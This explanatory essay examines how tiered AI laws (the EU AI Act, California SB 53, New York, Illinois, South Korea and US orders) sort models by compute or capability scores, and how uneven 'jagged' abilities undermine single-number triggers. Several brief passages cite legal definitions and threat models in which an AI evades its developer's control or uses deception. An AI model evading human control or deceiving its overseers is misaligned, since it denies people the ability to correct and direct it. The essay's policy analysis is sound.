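# Tiered AI regulation and uneven AI capabilities: can one number sort the models?

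## How regulatory tiers work and why uneven abilities are a problem for them

Tiered AI regulation sorts AI models, or the companies that develop them, into classes with different legal duties. The developer of a modest model may only have to publish some documentation. The developer of one of the most powerful models may also have to test it for dangerous abilities, report accidents and guard it against theft. The aim is to supervise the riskiest systems without burdening small firms with heavy duties or overwhelming the regulator.

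Other fields have long regulated in tiers, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a review of policy options for that state, gives several examples. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and the European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. AI models are usually sorted by one number, most often the amount of computation used to train them. But a single number does not show how uneven a model's abilities are. The same model can outdo experts at one skill and fail at another that most people find easy. How much this unevenness matters for the law depends on what the number is used for.

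### From a measurement to a duty

A regulatory tier is a class of AI models together with the duties that apply to it. A model enters a tier when it meets a measured condition, called the trigger, which is usually a cut-off on some quantity. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the trigger is training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meeting it creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", and developers of models in that class must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Legislators can change the trigger or lighten the duties independently of each other.

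Whoever drafts such a rule has to start with the risks and work back to a threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, break the work into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what to require above that value. The difficulty starts with the metric. Nobody can measure an AI model's risk directly, the way a laboratory can measure the lead in a child's toy and compare it with the American limit of 100 parts per million. The drafter therefore needs a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the risk.

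Training compute, the total amount of computation used in training, is a rather distant proxy for risk. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to go with better text prediction, better prediction with more capability, and more capability with more risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, and the imperfections compound. If every link were linear with a correlation of 0.9, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, compute would correlate with risk at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The 0.9 is invented and probably too high for the last link, since risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

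Four numbers are the main candidates for a trigger:

- Training compute: the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training the model.
- Pretraining loss: how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so that lower is better.
- A capability index: one general score per model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI.
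- A score on one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks.

Compute, loss and test scores become available to a developer in roughly that order. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the computers can check the figure. Loss can be measured only after the first stage of training, and test scores are most informative once training is complete. Very roughly, the later measures also track risk more closely. Heim and Koessler expect a trade-off between how easily a quantity can be measured and how well it tracks risk.

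Loss is the newest of the four in the policy debate. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a working example of the capability index. Epoch AI likens it to an IQ test and set its arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

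*The California Report* notes that a drafter could also count a company's employees or a model's users. Uneven abilities don't affect those numbers, because they measure the developer or the market, but for the same reason they are weak evidence of what a model can do.

### Three jobs for one number

Much of the quarrel over thresholds comes from using one number for several jobs.

Regulatory tiers are used partly to decide who must report and test. A rough proxy is often good enough for this, because crossing the threshold only starts an inquiry. In American ecological risk assessments, officials likewise first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and only then study the site more thoroughly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat compute as an initial filter of this kind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems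 while they are in use, still treats compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen, but not as a regime for what happens after training.

Stating how dangerous a model is, and how much danger is too much, is a different job. Older industries do this with probabilities. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk unacceptable if a plant gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. A similar limit for AI might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues regard such limits as the most principled, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions alone.

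To choose safeguards, Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which track risk better than compute does and are easier to evaluate than risk itself. Under their procedure, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which capabilities would push risk past that limit, and ties safeguards to those capabilities. A threshold for a harmful skill, such as cyberattack, is called a dangerous-capability threshold.

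A number that is good enough for the first job can be quite wrong for the others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the AI Act confuses these jobs, because its wording suggests that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm. Legislators may have good practical reasons to put the heaviest duties on only some models, the paper argues, but that does not mean the rest are incapable of such harm. Heim and Koessler offer a sensible working rule: the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties based on it should be. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

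### Missed models and needless captures

A trigger can miss a model that is dangerous in some skill, or needlessly capture one that doesn't pose the risk the tier is for. Heim and Koessler call such thresholds underinclusive and overinclusive, and they expect a high cut-off to produce the first error and a low one the second. If the proxy stays the same, moving the cut-off mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, the drafter needs a better proxy.

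Regulatory tiers can miss dangerous specialised models. AI tools for narrow biological tasks, such as predicting the structure of proteins, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. If one of these tools were dangerous, a compute trigger designed for general-purpose models would very likely miss it. A capability index could miss it too. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable within their domain, because the index rewards performance across many benchmarks.

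Capturing a model needlessly is also easier to correct than missing one. A developer who faces needless duties has good reason to complain and can support the complaint with test results. Nobody has to test a missed model, so the error draws no such complaint. This difference matters most when the number serves as a filter, because later testing can exempt models that were caught needlessly but doesn't reach those the filter let through. A filter should therefore probably err towards catching too many models, as long as the duties attached to it are light. The case for this is much weaker when expensive safeguards depend directly on the number.

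### Jaggedness

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the unevenness of machine abilities in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

The current word for it comes from Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave some of the consultants access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and had others work without AI. On a set of 18 tasks about developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. A second group had to solve a business case that the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond the model's ability. There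 the help did harm. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarises the published version of the study, 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received an overview of how to prompt it. The "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between the two sorts of task, which people could not see from how hard the tasks looked. The experiment measured people working with a model, and it used a single case outside the frontier, so it shows that such holes existed in 2023 and says little about how many there were. (A related phrase, "jagged intelligence", goes back to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to a footnote in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).)

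Models have improved enormously since then but are still uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on elementary questions. The five best models, from a generation capable of breakthroughs in mathematics, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each.

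Regulation needs a stricter definition of "jagged", and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. It compares a model's capability profile, a list of its scores on each skill, with the profile of a human population. No person is equally good at everything, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Under this definition, a model that outperforms people by the same large margin at every skill is not jagged at all.

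### Three models with the same average

To compare skills as different as cyberattack and visual reasoning, one needs a common unit. Morris and colleagues use the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. The calculation subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

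On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (z = 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the same model scored 41% (z = −1.02). The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, which is slightly above the human average. Used alone, that mean understates the model's mathematical ability and obscures its below-average visual reasoning.

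Now take three imaginary models and four skills, all scored in this unit:

| Model | Cyberattack | Biology | Visual reasoning | Long-term planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, a score of 1 beats about 84% of people, a score of 3 beats all but about one in 740, and a score of −1 beats only about 16%. What a score means also depends on who these people are. Among adults in general, a person who scores 3 at cyberattack might be no more than a competent professional. For cybersecurity, Morris and colleagues suggest a comparison with experts, so the people in the first two columns are best thought of as trained practitioners.

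Suppose a legislature wants a tier for models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and uses the average score as the trigger. All three models average 1, so a cut-off at 1 or below puts them all in the tier, which makes A and C needless captures. Any higher cut-off leaves them all out, and B becomes a missed model. No cut-off on the average singles out B, the only one that stands out in the two skills the legislature fears.

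A trigger set at a score of 2 or more on either cyberattack or biology catches B and leaves out A and C. Even a single number, the mean of those two scores, would separate B from the other two, since it is 1 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C. The overall average fails because it lets weak visual reasoning, which has little to do with this tier's purpose, cancel out strength at cyberattack. Measuring unevenness would not help either, because a measure of spread like the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is the same for B and C.

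*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that, for people who use AI at work, a high average does not make a model easy to work with if its reliability varies from task to task and they cannot tell where it will fail. A regulator who looks only at the average is in one way worse off than these users, who discover a weakness when the model fails them. The regulator may not learn of B's strength at cyberattack until someone uses B in an attack.

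Morris and colleagues observe, however, that catastrophic acts rarely rest on one narrow skill, and that a very jagged system may lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan without human help. B is poor at long-term planning, so it might be dangerous as a tool for a person who can do the planning but much less dangerous when acting alone. Morris and colleagues also think that dangerous spikes become more likely as a model's general level rises, which would make a general score somewhat useful as an early warning. A legislature that worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control might care more about C, whose planning is exceptional, than about B, and would then need a different trigger for the same three profiles.

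The example also doesn't show how often the problem arises, and its scores cancel exactly, unlike real ones. If models that are strong in one skill were nearly always strong in the rest, profiles like B and C would be rare, and the average would sort models almost as well as the full profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in mathematics and visual reasoning were about 3 standard deviations apart. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, so the gap shrank to about 1.8 while the average rose from 0.49 to 1.38. This is some evidence that a model's abilities can become more even as it improves, but it comes from only two tests and two models that Google has since replaced.

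## Finding out what a law's number decides

Four parts of a tiered AI law determine its number's effect: the number itself, what it is a proxy for, who can rebut or override it, and which duties follow. These parts are often in different articles. It also helps to read the definitions before the number, because nearly all of these laws cover only general-purpose models. A specialised model falls outside them however much computation went into it.

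### The EU's number creates a presumption

The EU's AI Act has the most elaborate trigger. Article 51 sets out when a model falls into the Act's strictest class for general-purpose models, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had left it unchanged.

A model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators should judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also put a model there by decision if its capabilities or its impact are equivalent. The figure of 10²⁵ operations appears only in the law's next paragraph, which presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities. It is then up to the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to argue otherwise.

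Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. So the 10²⁵ threshold is a proxy for being at the frontier, which is itself a proxy for systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the models in the class may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts. A definition that moves with the frontier ranks models against each other and does not measure how dangerous any of them is. Suppose the best models score 2 on cyberattack, in the unit of the earlier example, and two years later the best score 4. A model that still scores 2 has fallen behind the frontier, although it can do everything it could before. That is reasonable if defenders have caught up, as they may have in software, where they can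 use the newer models to find and fix flaws. It is harder to see why a model that could help someone make a biological weapon should become harmless because a better one exists.

As training runs grow, models well behind the frontier also pass the fixed threshold of 10²⁵. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of regulation that needs no new statute. The same paragraph lets it add benchmarks and indicators, so it could in principle write scores on particular skills into the rules. At the end of July 2026, the compute threshold was still 10²⁵.

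A provider's duties depend on its model's class, and Lenhart, Adams and colleagues list them in their history of several legal definitions of AI models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Open-source models get lighter treatment in the lower class but not in the higher one.

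### Whether a weakness lets a model out, or one skill brings it in

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. Under Article 52, it can argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes the test as showing that those capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models.

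So a provider can escape by showing weaknesses. The Act does not settle which weaknesses count, and for uneven models that makes all the difference. Take the three imaginary models from the first section. A scores 1 on everything, B scores 3 on cyberattack and biology but −1 on visual reasoning and planning, and C has the reverse pattern. Suppose all three passed 10²⁵ operations, and the most advanced model scores 2 on all four skills. There are at least four ways to compare them with it:

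- If a model must match the frontier in every skill to stay in the class, all three get out.
- If only its average must match, all three get out again, since each averages 1.
- If matching in any one skill is enough, B and C stay and A gets out.
- If only cyberattack and biology count, because those are the skills feared, B alone stays.

The last of these seems the best reading. Under Article 52, the provider has to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and poor visual reasoning is no evidence of that in a model that excels at breaking into networks. But the Act leaves room for other readings, because it defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a phrase that Lenhart and colleagues criticise as vague. The provider of a model like B could honestly submit a long list of benchmarks on which the model trails, and the Commission would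 need to ask for the two that matter. Guidance that required evidence for each skill would close this gap without changing the statute.

For a model below the line, the answer depends on whether it is general-purpose. If it is, the Commission can probably designate it for one dangerous skill. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and it must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, these are:

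- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

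The list doesn't name any dangerous skill. To designate B for its skill at cyberattack, the Commission would have to rely on the criterion about evaluations and on the words "or an impact" in Article 51. The text seems to allow this, but most of the list describes a large, broadly capable, widely used model, so it would be harder to argue for designating an obscure model with a single exceptional skill.

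The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as systemic-risk models, not specialised ones. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Under a rough test in the Commission's guidelines, which Lenhart and colleagues reproduce, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions are possible in both directions, and the guidelines' examples of models outside the definition include some that exceed the figure but only transcribe speech or generate music. A tool that predicts protein structures would almost certainly be outside as well, so the Commission could not designate it even with proof that it was dangerous.

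### California's number has no rebuttal

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks, so this law doesn't cover the specialised biological tool either. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, carries the full text as *California SB 53* (2025).

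The published estimate of a model's compute often differs from the legal figure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that such estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. SB 53 also counts compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's count is wider still and includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. Both laws therefore count later training, which pretraining loss does not reflect.

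The statute applies to a developer who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, so a company can fall under the law before training is complete. The wording also seems to exempt developers who adapt other people's models. If a small firm downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²³, the result is a frontier model because the original run counts. But the firm itself used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so on a plain reading it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the statute, even if its fine-tuning made the model much better at one dangerous skill.

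The law also divides developers by a second number, their revenue. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers". Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the model reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

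A developer cannot avoid these requirements by showing that its model is weak, and no official can extend them to a model below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. Until then, the statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

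The only adjustment mechanism is a yearly review. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to enact any change. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour compute over tests of dangerous skills.

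Maldonado would accept less predictability for more accuracy. The Biden administration first used the 10²⁶ line in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to reach it, and Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. A drafter could get some predictability and some accuracy by using the compute line only to select models for further testing, but SB 53's definitions don't provide for later tests.

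### Catastrophe defined by its outcome

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must occur in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

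The definition covers help with a biological weapon even if a person is in charge throughout, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. The likely danger from model B is as a tool for a person who does the planning, so the definition apparently would not cover a cyberattack carried out that way, however large the damage.

### States that copied California, and South Korea

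New York and Illinois have since adopted much the same law. New York's RAISE Act originally differed in two ways that matter for uneven models. It set a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and it covered models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to Maldonado. This made the states' laws consistent but removed the only provision aimed at models that gain a skill without a large training run of their own.

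In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law, SB 315. It was the first to require yearly independent third-party audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' definitions nearly identical. The duties differ a little more. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and their maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

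South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses cumulative training compute, but the legislature left the threshold to a presidential decree, and the government set it at 10²⁶. Developers of AI systems above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for handling safety incidents. Setting the number by decree is a simple way to avoid California's difficulty, since the government can change it without returning to the legislature.

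### In Washington, spending tiers and a classified benchmark

No federal statute sorts frontier models into tiers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It kept the 10²⁶ line but, unlike the state laws, counted a company as even an ordinary frontier developer only if its revenue was above $50 million. It would also have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, which would probably have affected the laws of California, New York and Illinois most.

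The successor bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the "large" tier covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The "very large" tier covers those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. In the very large tier, licensed outside reviewers would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate.

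Spending is a poor guide to what any particular model can do, though it may be a fair guide to which companies can afford an audit. One of the sponsors, Scott Franklin, defended using it as a way to spare smaller innovators. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, also counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI spending. A company just below a spending threshold could therefore cross it by testing its models more thoroughly, though the incentive to test less is probably slight at these sums.

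The bill improves on California's law in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon as well as a biological one, provided the help is not otherwise publicly available. It would therefore cover the person who uses model B as a tool.

In early September, LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

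The executive branch has gone further towards a tier based on one skill. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Model B should exceed that level, but Model C should not.

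The tier is voluntary, however. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a window for government review before release, which developers can choose to use. A classified threshold also fails two of the criteria that California's reviewers must apply, since developers cannot easily tell in advance whether they will cross it and outsiders cannot check the result. There are presumably good reasons for secrecy, since attackers might learn something from a public test and developers could train their models to stay under the threshold. But a legislature attaching binding duties to such a score would have to provide some way to challenge it.

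### An accord without a number

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, not a tier for systems far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that he ordered federal agencies on the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

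The accord asks companies that train and deploy "frontier models" to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees it all. The controls should monitor capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, depends on compute, a benchmark or any other measure. In practice the accord covers the companies that signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for them as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

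The companies could still adopt a number, since they promised to meet and agree on standards. In November, OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the proposal as a way to further the accord's goals, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Any limit the companies agreed on would be voluntary unless a government wrote it into law.

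### The lower line for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the clearest attempt at a numerical tier for one domain, but the order is no longer in force. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes its two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model" as complementary. One defined it in words, as a large model trained on broad data that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

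That definition covers the right part of a model's profile. B would probably meet it on cyberattack and biology, and its poor visual reasoning wouldn't matter. But "high levels of performance" is not a number, and a developer could not know before training whether its model would qualify. The order's other definition therefore set provisional compute thresholds, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as organisms' genetic code, the threshold was 10²³.

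The lower line was a thousand times lower, which more than allowed for the roughly hundredfold gap in compute between specialised biological tools and general-purpose models. It must also have threatened to capture many harmless research tools, but the duty was mainly to report. It had blind spots of its own. A model trained on a mixture in which biological sequences made up a minority of the data would have faced the ordinary line, as would a specialised model for chemistry or hacking. (The EU's figure of 10²³ has nothing to do with this. It helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.)

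Trump revoked the order on entering office in 2025. California copied the 10²⁶ line and left out the biological one.

### Which of the three jobs each number does

The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, and the accord, which has no number.

| Law or order | Number | What it stands for | Rebuttal or override | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Capabilities equal to those of the most advanced models | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below the line and amend the figure | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
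| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Models at the frontier; developers with ample resources | None for a single model; yearly review, then new legislation | Model reports and incident reports; for large developers, a published risk framework |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Much as in California | Similar, with faster incident reports; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
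| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Advanced AI systems | Government can change the figure by decree | Assess and reduce risks, handle incidents |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified score on cyber tests | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Taking part is voluntary | None binding; government review before release |
| US Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²³ for biological data | Models with skills that threaten security or health | Department of Commerce could replace the figures | Report to the government |

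All the compute figures do the first of the three jobs from the previous section, which is to select the developers who must report and test. The EU's figure also triggers the duty to reduce risks and secure the model. That is a lot to base on a crude proxy, but it is defensible because developers can rebut the classification. California attaches less to its figure, so it has less need for a rebuttal option. Its revenue test has a purpose outside the three, which is to identify the developers who can bear the cost.

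The second job is to state how much danger is too much, and California's law does this only partly in numbers. Its figures of fifty people and $1 billion set how bad the outcome must be, but it describes how likely the outcome must be only as "foreseeable and material". The British nuclear limit mentioned earlier gives a probability per year. Under California's wording, two developers could accept very different chances of the same catastrophe and both believe that they were managing the risk.

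A model's profile matters most for the third job, choosing safeguards, and California lets companies set the numbers. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. The state can hold the company to its published framework, but the statute sets no minimum for the thresholds. A developer of model B could set a strict or lax threshold for cyberattack, and would have to publish it either way.

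## Deciding when one score can stand for many abilities: lessons from intelligence testing

One general score can sort AI models well if a model that is strong in one skill is usually strong in the others. Psychologists have studied whether people's abilities follow this pattern since 1904. They largely agree on the statistics but still disagree about what causes the pattern. People drafting AI rules can use much of the statistics without taking a side on the cause, though some of it may not apply to machines.

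### Spearman's one-factor model

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared the exam results of boys at an English preparatory school with their musical ability and with how well they could tell two tones apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively, meaning that boys who were above average on one tended to be above average on the other. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means no such tendency.) Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and classics and mathematics at 0.70. Musical ability correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling tones apart (0.40, the lowest figure). Some of these figures come from only 22 boys, but later researchers have found the same pattern of positive correlations so often that even Spearman's critics accept it.

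Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, g, that enters into every test. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927) he split each score into two parts:

score = loading × g + √(1 − loading²) × s

Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, and its value is the same for every test. The term s is specific to one test and unrelated to g or to the s of any other test. The score, g and s are all measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading is the correlation between the test and g, and its square is the share of the differences in scores that g accounts for. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the loading at 0.70 for music and 0.86 for mathematics, so g accounted for 49% of the differences between boys in music and 74% in mathematics.

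The model makes a strong prediction. If two tests share nothing but g, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 correlate at 0.63. For any four tests A, B, C and D, it follows that

r(AB) × r(CD) = r(AC) × r(BD)

because both sides contain the same four loadings. One set of correlations in Spearman's book fits exactly, since 0.80 × 0.09 and 0.30 × 0.24 both equal 0.072.

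The prediction failed as psychologists gave larger and more varied sets of tests. Spearman himself reported that four arithmetic tests, taken by about 200 boys, correlated with each other much more than g could explain. Psychologists call what such tests share beyond g a group factor. Similar AI skills, such as writing software and breaking into it, could well share a group factor too.

### Rival explanations of the same correlations

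The American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain intelligence without g. In 1938 he claimed to have a test of seven independent abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Spearman and Hans Eysenck soon showed that the seven were correlated, according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post defending g. Thurstone later accepted that a general ability might underlie them.

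The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model follows that compromise. It groups narrow skills under broad abilities, such as visual processing or quantitative ability, and places g at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus on a hierarchy of this kind. When John Carroll analysed a battery of 29 tests, g accounted for 59% of the variation the tests had in common, and nine narrower factors accounted for the other 41%. A regulator could therefore test a skill closely related to a dangerous one and learn something about the dangerous skill that the general score would not reveal.

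A hierarchy describes the correlations but doesn't explain them. Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman for decades, thought they could be explained without a general ability. In his model, the mind contains many small independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, calculates that if one test uses a fraction p₁ of the bonds and another uses p₂, they should correlate at √(p₁ × p₂). Tests that use 81% and 49% of the bonds would then correlate at 0.63. Spearman's model gives the same figure for loadings of 0.9 and 0.7, so that correlation can't show which model is right.

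Tredoux objects that a bond which can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed what he was supposed to explain away. But this objection does not disprove the equivalence.

Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) offer another account in *A dynamical model of general intelligence*. They propose that mental abilities help each other develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. They show that this process, which they call mutualism, can make all the abilities correlate without any single underlying cause.

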